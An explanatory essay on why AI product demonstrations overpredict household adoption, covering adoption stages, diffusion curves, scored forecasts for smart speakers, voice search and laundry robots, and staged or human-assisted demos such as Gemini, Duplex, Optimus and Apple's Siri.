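# Why AI demonstrations overpredict how fast households adopt AI products

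## The stages between a demonstration and daily use

Companies usually introduce household AI products, such as voice assistants, robot vacuums and refrigerators that track their contents, with a demonstration under conditions the company has chosen. Journalists, investors and engineers then tend to forecast household use from what they saw. Most of these forecasts have been too high. Households took up voice assistants, home robots and internet-connected kitchen appliances later than the demonstrations suggested, in smaller numbers or for fewer purposes. The main exception is the chatbot, which reached a very large public within a few years. Explaining both the pattern and the exception requires following a product from its demonstration to the point where a family uses it in an ordinary week and its maker earns enough to keep it running.

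### The products

A voice assistant is software that answers a spoken request or carries it out. Apple brought one to a mass market in October 2011, when it built Siri into the iPhone 4S. Apple (2011) illustrated it with everyday requests, such as asking whether the owner would need an umbrella at the weekend, asking what the traffic was like nearby, and setting a reminder to call Mom on getting home. The company released Siri as a beta, an unfinished version open to the public.

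A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with a voice assistant that stays on in a room and responds when someone says a trigger word. Amazon introduced the first one, the Echo, with its assistant Alexa, in November 2014. It cost $199, or $99 for Amazon Prime subscribers (AFP, 2014, *Amazon debuts Siri-style virtual assistant in speaker*), and at first only people Amazon invited could buy one. Most of the computing happens on Amazon's servers, so each request costs the company a little money.

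Smart appliances are household machines with a network connection that lets the owner check or control them from elsewhere, and many have a screen or camera. The South Korean manufacturer LG Electronics introduced an internet refrigerator in June 2000 at more than $20,000. In October 2002 it launched one in the United States for $8,000, and the Taipei Times (2002) described a function that reminded owners when food had passed its use-by date. LG was also introducing an internet microwave, air conditioner and washing machine. Twelve years later, LG (2014) launched a service in South Korea that let people control a refrigerator, washing machine or oven by sending it chat messages from a phone.

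The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) counts a machine as a robot only if it has "a degree of autonomy" in moving about or handling things. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics* (2025) defines a consumer robot as one that a layperson can set up and run safely without training. Floor cleaners, lawn mowers, companion robots and motorised aids for disabled people all qualify. The Swedish appliance maker Electrolux began selling the first commercial home robot, a vacuum cleaner named Trilobite, in late 2001. The American company iRobot followed with Roomba in 2002 and had sold a million by 2004, according to Fortune (2013). Humanoid home robots, which have arms and hands for general chores, are only now coming to market.

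### Seven stages

A product has to get through seven stages before a demonstration has come true in an ordinary home.

| Stage | What has happened | What records it |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | The company demonstrates the capability on its own terms | Videos, press reports, test results |
| On sale | Households can order the product at a stated price | Launch date and price |
| Bought | A household obtains it, by purchase, gift or sign-up (this is adoption) | Units sold, share of households that own one |
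| Set up | Someone connects it and gets it working | Activations |
| Used weekly | Someone uses it at least once a week, for anything | Weekly active users |
| Used for the task shown | The household uses it for the job in the demonstration | Logs or surveys that separate tasks |
| Paid for | Subscriptions, purchases or other income cover the cost of making and running it | Revenue per customer set against cost |

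Products can stall at any of these stages. Whirlpool, the American appliance maker, showed a self-driving floor cleaner at an exhibition in 1959 but never brought it to market. Electrolux got further with the disc-shaped prototype it unveiled on 1 December 1997, promising that it would clean a room of any size or shape without human help. The company had no immediate plans to manufacture it but hoped it would become a standard item in homes worldwide. Moyes (1997) reported in *Clean-living robot moves into the sitting room* that Electrolux expected mass production within a few years and a shop price of about £500.

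The predicted timing was fair, since Trilobite reached Swedish shops four years later, but the predicted price was not. Electrolux expected to charge 1,500 euros, over £900 at the exchange rate of the time. The launch announcement, Electrolux's *World's first automatic vacuum cleaner soon in shops*, describes the machine as "a completely new product compared to the prototype" that the press had seen in 1997. Owners also had to lay magnetic strips near staircases and other openings to stop the machine from driving through, which the 1997 announcement did not mention.

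The Roomba was a simpler machine than the Trilobite and sold in far larger numbers. *Vacuum Cleaners (Annotated)*, from AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of artificial intelligence, puts the Roomba's price at a tenth of the Trilobite's. The Roomba ran on 512 bytes of working memory, and the most intelligent thing it did was avoid falling down stairs. Price seems to have mattered more than intelligence in moving from the second stage to the third. Electrolux had called the market's response to its prototype overwhelming. Even so, when it launched a new model twenty years after that prototype, the head of its home care business, Ola Nilsson, conceded that robots were "still a small portion of vacuums sold" (Electrolux 2017).

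Which stages matter most depends on the product. Siri came with the iPhone 4S, which people wanted for other reasons, so sales of the phone don't show how many owners talked to it. A free chatbot needs no delivery and almost no setup, so a household can start using it within minutes of hearing about it. For the Echo, the later stages were the doubtful ones. James McQuivey, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told AFP in 2014 that some people would buy it as a speaker, but that it would achieve its "real purpose" only when owners gave it tasks, shopping above all. A household that plays music on its Echo every day has reached the fifth stage and stopped there. If Amazon was counting on the shopping, the seventh stage is also in doubt.

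### Why the shares multiply

Each stage keeps only some of the households that reached the one before. Suppose, to take an invented example, that 30% of households buy a product, half of the buyers connect it, and 60% of those who connect it use it every week. Then

share of households using it weekly = 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.09, or 9%.

Out of 1,000 households, 300 buy the product, 150 connect it and 90 use it weekly. If 40% of those 90 use it for the task in the demonstration, that leaves 36 households. No single step looks disastrous, but a forecast that treated every buyer as a weekly user would be too high by a factor of more than three. A forecast that assumed every buyer used it for the demonstrated task would be too high by a factor of about eight.

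Small errors compound in the same way. A forecaster who overestimates each of the first three steps by a fifth enters 36%, 60% and 72%, and gets about 15.6%. That result is 73% too high, although few people would notice the error in any one input.

Multiplying the shares does not always produce a small forecast. Nearly everyone who buys a refrigerator plugs it in and uses it daily, so the later shares are close to one, and ownership is a good stand-in for use. A forecast should still include every stage, because leaving one out treats its share as 100%. Each percentage must also be applied to the right group. The 60% in the example applies to households that had connected the product, and applying it to all buyers would give 18% of households, double the right answer. The shares can also change together. A price cut may bring in less eager buyers, who connect the product less often, so doubling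 sales would not double use.

Forecasters therefore have to specify a stage and, if they are predicting use, a period. In the example, 30%, 15% and 9% are all correct figures for the same product on the same day. Published numbers seldom match the stage that a forecaster needs. In November 2019, Amazon announced that "tens of millions of customers" used Alexa each month. Unlike many figures, this one covers a set period, but it presumably includes people who set only one kitchen timer in a month, and it counts customers rather than households. AI100's figure of sixteen million Roombas "deployed" around the world is even less precise, and probably includes machines that had broken down or been put away.

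### Diffusion and its S-shaped curve

Diffusion is the spread of a product through a population over time. The American sociologist Everett Rogers gave the standard account in 1962, drawing on some five hundred earlier studies. The share of households that own a successful product usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. At first only a few enthusiasts buy it, people who have money to spare and tolerate faults. Buying speeds up as others see the product in their homes or hear about it, because each new owner can persuade more people. Growth is fastest in the middle, then slows as fewer people are left to persuade. The curve flattens at the market ceiling, the share of households that would ever adopt the product. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass expressed this pattern as a formula that forecasters still fit to sales of new products.

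Rogers also listed what people weigh when they decide: whether the new thing is better than what they have, whether it fits their habits, how hard it is to learn, whether they can try it first, and whether they can see it working for others. A demonstration gives strong evidence about whether a product is better and some evidence about whether it works for others. A family finds out on its own whether a robot vacuum suits a home full of cables and open staircases.

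Ownership and use follow separate curves. Hybrid corn seed, a classic case in research on adoption, took more than ten years to spread among Iowa farmers, and most adopters planted it on only a fraction of their land in the first years. Household devices behave similarly, but active use can also fall while ownership is still rising, if people stop using what they have bought. *AI as Normal Technology* makes a related distinction for AI as a whole, using different measures for inventions, products and adoption.

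The S shape makes it hard to forecast adoption from early sales. Near the bottom of the curve, a product that will end up in a tenth of homes can look much the same as one that will end up in nearly all of them.

### What it means to overpredict

A forecast based on a demonstration can overpredict adoption in three ways. It can put the date too early, if households adopt the product in the predicted numbers but years later. It can put the level too high, if adoption levels off well below the predicted share. Or it can assume too broad a use, if people use the product for only two or three of the twenty things in the demonstration.

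It is hard to tell whether the hope Electrolux expressed for robot vacuums in 1997 was too high or just too early. In 2017 it looked too high. By 2024 manufacturers were selling close to 20 million consumer robots a year, according to EMSNow's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*, most of them for domestic jobs such as cleaning floors and mowing lawns. Those sales make "too early" more plausible than it seemed in 2017, though they include replacements and are far short of a robot in every home.

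With internet refrigerators, the mistake seems to have been more in overestimating how many households would buy them. Bennett, a journalist who covered them in 2000, later wrote that the first generation "hardly sold". The refrigerators also did less than people had imagined. Samsung's Family Hub refrigerator of 2016 had cameras and an app that counted down the days until food should be eaten. Fortune (2016) noted that some people wanted a refrigerator that would notice the hot sauce running low and order more, which still did not exist. The magazine also thought the price was far above what most families would pay.

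A demonstration tends to run together three questions: whether a product works, whether it will sell, and whether people will keep using it. Tests under ordinary conditions help answer the first, prices and completed purchases help answer the second, and only records of use some months after purchase can settle the third. LG had largely answered the first question for its internet refrigerator by 2002, when the product worked and was in shops. The company was less sure of the second. *LGE launches a TV refrigerator equipped with digital multimedia features* (2004) described the internet appliances that LG had launched in several countries in 2001 as "blueprints for futuristic home appliances" and still referred to a "potential" market.

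For humanoid home robots, all three questions were open in the summer of 2026. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, was taking $200 deposits for its robot NEO, priced at $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that the first machines should reach American homes at the end of the year and that human operators would control them at first, because NEO could not yet work fully on its own. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, found the hands' sense of touch and control of force impressive, but thought that NEO needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. When an operator steers the robot through a chore, this shows that the body can do the job but leaves open whether the software can. Under the ISO definition, a machine that works only by teleoperation is a "robotic device", not a robot.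 The deposit is 1% of the purchase price, so the number of deposits is a weak guide to how many people will buy. Subscriptions depend on continued use, and a household would have to pay for about forty months before 1X took in as much as it would from one sale.

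## How earlier forecasts for voice assistants and home robots turned out

After an impressive demonstration, a forecaster can start by checking how accurate earlier forecasts for similar products were. Smart speakers are the best product to check because several firms published forecasts with a number and a year, and one survey has tracked ownership in the United States every year since 2017.

### Smart speakers in half of American homes

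In the autumn of 2017, three years after Amazon introduced the Echo, two research firms forecast that more than half of American households would have a smart speaker by 2022. Juniper Research expected over 70 million households, or 55%, according to Digital TV News' *Amazon Echo & Google Home* (2017). Forrester expected 66.3 million, or 51%, according to *Forrester Smart Speaker Forecast* (2017), an article on the trade site Voicebot.

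Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 12 and over who own a smart speaker rose from 7% in 2017 to 18% in 2018, 33% in 2021 and 35% in 2022. Growth then stopped, with ownership at 36% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The figure for January 2026 was 39%, but half of that year's 2,050 interviews came from a non-random sample. A month later, Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) put ownership among adults at 35%. The market shows little sign of renewed growth. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecast that worldwide shipments would fall 6% in 2026, partly because owners were waiting longer to replace their speakers.

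These surveys count people, while Juniper and Forrester counted households. A whole family may share one speaker, and a teenager who uses it every day may not report owning it, so the household figure is likely to be higher. Advanced Television's *AI redefining the smart speaker market* (2026) reports that half of US households with internet access owned a smart speaker or smart display, according to the research firm Parks Associates. That is about 1.3 times the Edison figure for the same year. If the ratio was the same in 2022, 35% of people corresponds to about 45% of households.

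The conversion favors the forecasters, since Parks left out homes without internet access and counted displays. Even so, Juniper's 55% was about a fifth too high, or more than half too high if the true household share was closer to 35%. Forrester's 51% was between an eighth and nearly a half too high. Ownership seems to have reached roughly the level Forrester predicted, but about four years later than forecast. These errors are much smaller than the reputation of technology forecasts might suggest.

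Forecasters did better over one year. Early in 2017 the analytics company VoiceLabs predicted that 24.5 million voice devices would ship that year, bringing the total in American homes to more than 30 million, according to MarTech's *More than 30 million voice assistants in US homes*. The 18% ownership in the 2018 survey corresponds to about 50 million people, which is reasonably consistent with 30 million devices.

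The fast early growth helps to explain why the forecasts were too high. Ownership grew by 11 percentage points between the 2017 and 2018 surveys. Adding another 11 points a year would have given a forecast of 62% of people by 2022, which is worse than either firm's. Juniper and Forrester evidently expected growth to slow, but not by as much as it did.

Forrester also made a much more modest forecast in *Smart Speakers Are Gradually Accelerating The Adoption Of Smart Home Devices*, that one household in five would own some other smart home device by 2022. In Pew Research Center's survey of February 2026, 18% of adults had a smart doorbell, 13% a robot vacuum and 11% a smart thermostat. The comparison is rough, because Pew asked four years after the forecast date and counted these devices only if the owner said they had AI features. But close to a fifth of adults had a smart doorbell, even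 before counting light bulbs and simpler devices, so the forecast looks about right and may have been low.

### Half of all searches by 2020

For several years marketing articles repeated the prediction that by 2020 people would speak half of all their internet searches. Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* traces it to a September 2014 interview in the magazine Fast Company with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. About 10% of Baidu's queries were spoken at the time, and a much smaller share used pictures. Ng said that if progress continued at that rate, at least half of all searches would use images or speech in five years. Dataconomy's *In 5 years 50% of our search queries* quotes Ng saying much the same at a public meeting.

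The investor Mary Meeker then included the figure in a widely read annual report on internet trends. Later writers credited it to the measurement company comScore, but SISTRIX, a search software company, traced the references back and found that comScore's study of voice contains no such number. As the claim was repeated, it lost the mention of images and Ng's condition that progress continue at the same rate, and the year changed from 2019 to 2020.

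The outcome is poorly documented. ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* puts spoken queries at about 13% of searches in 2019 "by some estimations", without naming a source, and the figure excludes image searches. The true share would have to be several times higher for the popular version of the forecast to have been right. The same article cites an Adobe survey in which 48% of American adults said they used voice for web searches. That result doesn't confirm the forecast, because Adobe measured the share of people who use voice search and the forecast was about the share of searches.

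Forecasts of what voice assistants would earn are harder to judge. IAB's *Implications of Voice for Marketing Purposes*, a 2018 report from the American advertising industry's trade body, cites a prediction from the bank RBC that Alexa could bring in more than $10 billion by 2020. Nobody outside Amazon can check that number, because the company does not report Alexa's revenue separately. Juniper expected voice advertising to reach $19 billion worldwide by 2022, according to PYMNTS's *In Five Years 50 Percent Of US Homes Will Have Voice Assistants*. That figure assumed a business that hardly existed. A year after Echo's rivals went on sale, IAB was still warning its members that Amazon and Google sold no advertising on their devices to promote voice apps.

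### Robots and laundry

Predictions of a robot in every home tend to have no date, so they can't be proven wrong. In 1997, for example, Electrolux hoped its robot vacuum would become a standard item in homes worldwide. Twenty-eight years later, Pew Research Center put ownership among American adults at 13%. The figure would be somewhat higher if it included owners who did not think of their robot vacuums as using AI.

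The most precisely dated forecast for a household robot skill came from a survey of AI researchers. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. One milestone was folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Thirty respondents considered that task in the spring of 2016, and their combined answer gave even odds of AI doing it within 5.6 years, or by around the start of 2022. Alexander graded the survey's milestones in a 2023 essay, *Through a Glass Darkly*, and judged that no machine had yet done it.

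In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed some of the earlier respondents for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The median answer from sixteen of them was a 55% chance that a machine would fold laundry to this standard within ten years, but a quarter put the chance at 27% or less and a quarter at 90% or more. When Grace's team repeated the full survey in 2022, the forecast was even odds by 2027. It barely changed in autumn 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran a third round with 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

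Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for laundry became five and a half years later. Alexander suspects that respondents often pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard but solvable problem, then pick the same number when asked again later. Across all the milestones, the median forecast date moved three years later over the same period, so this habit explains only part of the answers overall, but nearly all of the change for laundry.

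### The scores

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceLabs, early 2017 | Over 30 million voice devices in US homes by the end of 2017 | Edison Research: 18% of people aged 12 and over owned a smart speaker in 2018, about 50 million | About right |
| Forrester, October 2017 | Smart speakers in 51% of US households by 2022 | Edison Research: 35% of people in 2022, perhaps 45% of households | Too high, or about four years early |
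| Juniper, November 2017 | Smart speakers in 55% of US households by 2022 | The same | Too high |
| Forrester, October 2017 | Another smart home device in 21% of US households by 2022 | Pew Research Center: smart doorbells alone at 18% of adults in 2026 | About right, perhaps low |
| Andrew Ng, September 2014 | Half of searches by speech or image within five years | ICS-digital: perhaps 13% by voice in 2019 | Too high, on weak evidence |
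| RBC, by 2018 | Alexa revenue above $10 billion by 2020 | Amazon publishes no figure | Open |
| AI researchers, 2016 | A machine folds laundry like a shop worker by about the start of 2022 | Alexander: not done by 2023 | Too early |

Four of the seven forecasts were too optimistic, two held up, and one is impossible to judge. The four are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Juniper and Forrester forecast the same product within weeks of each other, from the same early sales, and would probably have been right or wrong together.

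### How often technology forecasts come true

Few researchers have gone back to check old technology forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews this small literature. Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, compared with 14% of longer ones.

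For a five-year forecast aimed at 2022, the window runs from mid-2020 to mid-2023. Ownership in 2023 was 36% of people, or about 46% of households, so the Juniper and Forrester forecasts both fail, as most in this count do. The 38% success rate is not in itself evidence of optimism, because a miss can be early or late.

Other studies found forecasts more accurate because of the subjects they covered and the criteria they used, and both matter for household products. In 2002, Albright reviewed forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and judged about 80% of those on computing and communications correct, against less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti had ten senior army scientists grade 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found the overall accuracy quite high. But they counted a prediction as entirely true if a tested prototype existed, if someone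 offered the system for sale, or if any technologically advanced country used it even experimentally. They chose this rule because weapons purchases depend on wars and politics as well as on engineering.

For household products, their test ends at the first or second of the seven stages. LG's internet refrigerator would have passed it in 2002. Using high accuracy on this test to support a forecast of ownership makes the same leap as forecasting from a demonstration.

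A 2013 study by Halal, also covered in the review, did measure adoption. Each forecast named the year in which a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and over ten years the average error ranged from three years in one direction to one year in the other. This is encouraging, though the check apparently relied on expert opinion about whether a technology had reached 30%. By Edison's measure, smart speakers passed 30% in the United States between the 2020 and 2021 surveys, about six years after the Echo appeared.

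In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on past questions, predicted developments in AI, energy, weapons and other fields. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to reach an answer. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. That rule may do less well for a new product, since with two years of data on smart speakers, a straight line was the worst forecast available.

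### Whether the failures are a fair sample

People remember and write about forecasts that failed badly. The voice search claim, for example, survives mostly in articles that debunk it. A collection of well-known forecasts will therefore contain too many failures, so four misses out of seven is not a reliable estimate of the general failure rate.

The organizations that published and repeated these forecasts also had little reason to check them. Research firms sell reports to companies deciding whether to enter a market, and big numbers get into the news. Trade bodies and suppliers then repeat them. IAB quoted Juniper's household forecast to marketers alongside encouragement from the head of a company that built voice apps and from an advertising executive who compared the opportunity to buying beachfront land in Malibu before anyone had heard of it. Juniper had forecast 870 million devices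 with voice assistants in the United States by 2022, but the IAB report printed the number as 870 billion, or about 2,600 per American.

I think optimism in the market research business, rather than demonstrations, explains part of this record. But it cannot explain the laundry forecast, since the researchers who answered that survey were not selling laundry robots. It also doesn't explain the tournament's energy forecasts. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. Both groups had an incentive to be accurate and were still too optimistic about equipment that someone had to build, pay for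 and install.

The same people made the opposite error about AI itself, underestimating its progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the probability of that at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated scores on three standard tests of language models. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later panel, in which the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed.

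The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. The researchers who expected laundry folding in 5.6 years expected a machine to match the best entrants in the undergraduate Putnam competition in 33.8 years. They expected machines to routinely prove publishable theorems in 43.4 years. As late as 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI systems had solved long-standing open problems by 2026.

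Alexander's grading is only limited evidence of how this bias developed. By that count, the 2016 panel predicted six milestones too early and six too late, while the 2022 panel predicted nine too late and none too early. The zero is uninformative, because the earliest date the 2022 panel gave for any milestone was 2024, so no forecast could have proved too early by 2023. The nine late predictions are still striking, because some of those milestones had already happened when the researchers filled in the survey.

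### Errors about capability and errors about adoption

Forecasting a household product means predicting both what the machine will be able to do and how many people will get one and use it. Researchers' predicted dates for machine capabilities were too early for laundry folding and too late for mathematics. Market researchers overestimated the number of smart speakers, but in at least one important case forecasters underestimated adoption.

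Forecasters in one survey underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected very rapid progress. Their median forecasts were close on most of the five technical tests, but they predicted a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the actual rate was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap arose because the organisers supplied an out-of-date starting figure. The true figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue is a poor measure of household use because it includes business customers, but ChatGPT's growth among ordinary users also surprised people.

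Speech recognition is the central skill of a voice assistant, and it improved faster than the researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected. Alexander estimates that by 2022 machines could transcribe speech in noisy rooms and varied accents as well as a person, some years ahead of the researchers' forecast. Yet ownership of smart speakers hardly changed between 2021 and 2025. This may be partly because the speakers in people's homes did not necessarily use the best laboratory systems. Still, poor speech recognition was evidently not what kept the two thirds of Americans without a smart speaker from getting one.

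Even specialists may find it hard to separate feasibility from adoption. Grace and colleagues told survey respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, build a system to do it within a year. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although the two questions are nearly equivalent. The researchers list several possible explanations, including that some respondents answered the question about occupations as if it were about adoption, despite the instruction.

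Forecasts seem to have been too optimistic most often about physical machines and devices that a household has to buy and install, and too pessimistic most often about skills that exist purely in software and services people can reach through a screen they already own. Albright's gap between computing and everything else fits this pattern. However, the number of cases is small and there are exceptions. The overdue milestones in the 2016 survey included telephone banking and the video game Angry Birds as well as laundry. A forecaster can use the pattern to choose the direction of an adjustment, but not its size.

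For home robots, predictions of when the technology will work and how fast households will adopt it both err on the optimistic side, and the errors add up. In late 2017, combining the researchers' date for laundry folding with Forrester's forecast for smart speakers would have put a laundry-folding robot in half of American homes around 2030, eight years after it first worked at the start of 2022. But the 2022 survey moved the laundry date to 2027, and smart speakers took nearly twelve years to reach half of homes with internet access. Those two corrections move the 2030 date to 2039, even if the robot goes on sale in the year it first works. 1X is also asking about a hundred times the Echo's price for NEO.

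## What to ask of a demonstration

Knowing how a company made its demonstration helps a forecaster decide how far to adjust an estimate based on it. The forecaster can ask whether the footage was live, whether a person was helping out of sight, how many attempts the company made, who chose the conditions, whether the product existed, and how long households then had to wait for it.

### Was it live, edited or simulated?

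Google introduced its Gemini language models in December 2023 with a video in which Gemini seemed to hold a spoken conversation about whatever a camera was pointing at. It commented on a drawing as the artist added each line, and explained a trick in which a coin seemed to disappear. Google disclosed in a footnote that it had shortened both Gemini's answers and the wait before each one, according to *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* in Tom's Hardware.

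The spoken conversation in Google's Gemini video never took place. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* quotes Google's explanation that it made the video "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Gemini answered in text, and Google left some of the prompts out of the video, according to *Google's Multimodal Challenger*. Viewers therefore couldn't tell how fast Gemini was, whether it could process live speech or moving pictures, or how much the prompts had helped.

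Google stood by the video. Its spokesperson told the BBC that the prompts and outputs were real, and Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" apart from the shortening (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, said Google had explained the method in a blog post for developers, according to Android Authority. The defence is fair with regard to the answers, since Gemini could evidently interpret a well-chosen still picture with a typed question. But nobody in a kitchen picks out the right frame for an assistant or types the question, and a pause of several seconds would spoil the conversation. The video gave no evidence that Gemini could work without this help or respond quickly enough.

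An unbroken shot at normal speed removes most of these doubts. It still doesn't reveal who is operating the product.

### Was a person helping out of sight?

In May 2018 Google showed Duplex, software that telephones a business and makes a booking in a human-sounding voice. According to Gizmodo, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it as entirely automated. A year later the New York Times tested the service for *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)*, and a call-centre worker made one of the calls.

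Google told the newspaper that people started about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in on about 15% of the calls the software started. About 64 of every 100 calls therefore ran without human help. In the newspaper's own tests, people made three of the four successful bookings, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019), but four bookings are too few to prove much.

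People made some of those calls as a matter of policy. Android Authority (2019) reported that Google might pass a booking to a person if the customer's name sounded like a prank, the phone number was not American or the restaurant was in a hotel. Google later announced in *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* that 99% of Duplex calls were fully automated. Those calls may have been easier than the restaurant bookings of 2019, but the demonstration seems to have been more premature than false. A diner may not care who made the call, but a forecaster has to, because a company pays call-centre staff for every call they make, which limits how many households it can afford to serve.

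In October 2024, several of Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots mingled with guests and served drinks at a company event near Los Angeles. PC Gamer reported that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and that they could walk right up to the robots. Both statements were correct. However, The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) quoted unnamed people who said that Tesla employees elsewhere were overseeing many of the robots' interactions with guests, though the robots walked by themselves.

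Fortune (2025) reported that at least one of Tesla's Optimus robots told a guest that a human was assisting it. It also cited a Los Angeles Times report that Tesla may have used operators because Musk made a late request to include the robots. Musk has often said that Optimus works without operators in other settings, and in October 2025 he described its movements in a martial arts clip as "AI, not tele-operated".

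A robot that isn't teleoperated may still be following a script rather than making its own decisions. The NESS's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024) distinguishes autonomous and teleoperated robots from pre-programmed ones, which follow a fixed set of instructions. A pre-programmed routine is good evidence about motors and balance, but it may fail if someone moves a chair. Teleoperation, as with 1X's NEO, tests the robot's body but not its software, though NEO's buyers know in advance that an operator may be driving it.

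### How many attempts were there, and who chose the conditions?

A company that films several attempts will naturally publish the best one. Suppose a robot succeeds in loading a dishwasher in 30% of its attempts, and the company films ten. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.03. The chance of at least one good take is therefore

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, or 97%.

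A robot that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one good take in ten attempts, and a robot that succeeds 90% of the time is practically certain to. The two videos would look the same, so seeing one hardly helps a viewer decide which robot the company has. A viewer who initially thought the two robots equally likely should put the chance of the better one at 51% after watching the best of ten attempts. If the company had filmed a single attempt and promised in advance to publish it whatever happened, a video of a success would raise that chance to 75%.

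Editing makes the bias much worse for a chore with several steps. If a robot has a 30% chance of succeeding at each of five steps, it would complete all five in a row about once in 400 attempts. If the company films each step separately ten times and joins the best takes, it has an 87% chance of ending up with a complete and convincing video.

These figures assume that attempts are independent and that nothing changes between them. In practice, a team adjusts the lighting, swaps awkward objects for easier ones and rewords the request until the product works. These changes raise the success rate in the filmed room but not in other people's kitchens.

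A demonstration is more informative when someone other than the company picks the objects. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers designed Laundroid, a $16,000 machine, to recognise each piece of clothing and fold it accordingly. When the company demonstrated it in 2018, the machine struggled with T-shirts that had not come from a basket prepared beforehand, according to Engadget (2019). The Verge's *Foldimate's laundry-folding machine actually works now* (2019) recounts that at the 2018 CES electronics show in Las Vegas, a reporter put in a black T-shirt that the software could not handle, and the machine broke.

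Visitors can also ask for a second run. In *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* (2025), John Gruber, who writes the Apple-focused site Daring Fireball, describes watching an Apple employee use software to make an email friendlier in June 2024. Gruber asked whether the result was the same for every group of journalists. The employee undid the change and ran the software again, and a few words came out differently. This was good evidence that the demonstration was live, since a recording would have repeated itself exactly. But two successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, because a rewrite that fails one time in five would still succeed twice in a row 64% of the time.

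### Did the product exist?

At Apple's June 2024 conference, journalists watched several of the company's new AI features working, but not the one that got the most attention. In the keynote video, a presenter asked Siri when her mother's flight was landing, and Siri seemed to find the answer in the presenter's messages and emails. Apple also promised that Siri would respond to what was on the screen and carry out tasks inside apps.

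Gruber ranks announced features by how far a company lets outsiders check them. At level 1, the company's staff demonstrate the feature to journalists. At level 2, journalists try it under supervision, and at level 3 outsiders run a test version on their own devices. Level 4 is release to ordinary customers. The personal Siri features were at level 0, because Apple had described them without demonstrating them to anyone. By March 2025, Apple had released none of them. Every feature it had released from Apple Intelligence, its collection of AI features, was one its staff had shown working the previous June.

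Apple ran a television commercial for the iPhone 16 in which Siri recalled the name of someone the owner had met months before. The fine print, which Stratechery's *Apple AI's Platform Pivot Potential* quotes, said that some features would arrive "over the next year". In March 2025 Apple postponed the features and withdrew the commercial.

Apple's executives denied showing vaporware, a product that a company promises but does not deliver. Craig Federighi, the head of software engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that Apple had "some real software" at the time, as 9to5Mac reported. In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025), Federighi said that a first version was working shortly before the conference and that Apple was confident it could release it by December or, failing that, by spring. After months of further work, that version still fell short of the quality customers expected,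 so Apple moved to a second design.

Gruber accepted this only in part. Daring Fireball's *Apple's Spin on the Personalized Siri Apple Intelligence Reset* (2025) concedes that some working code probably existed, but none of Gruber's sources in Apple's software group had seen it before the keynote. The article attributes the video's cuts back to the presenter at every step partly to long delays before Siri answered. BGR's *Report Reveals Behind-The-Scenes Drama Over Fake Siri Demo At WWDC 2024* quotes a former employee's account that members of the Siri team were also surprised, because they had never seen working versions. That account comes from Ma's *How Apple Fumbled Siri's AI Makeover*, which describes a team that could not settle on the basic technology.

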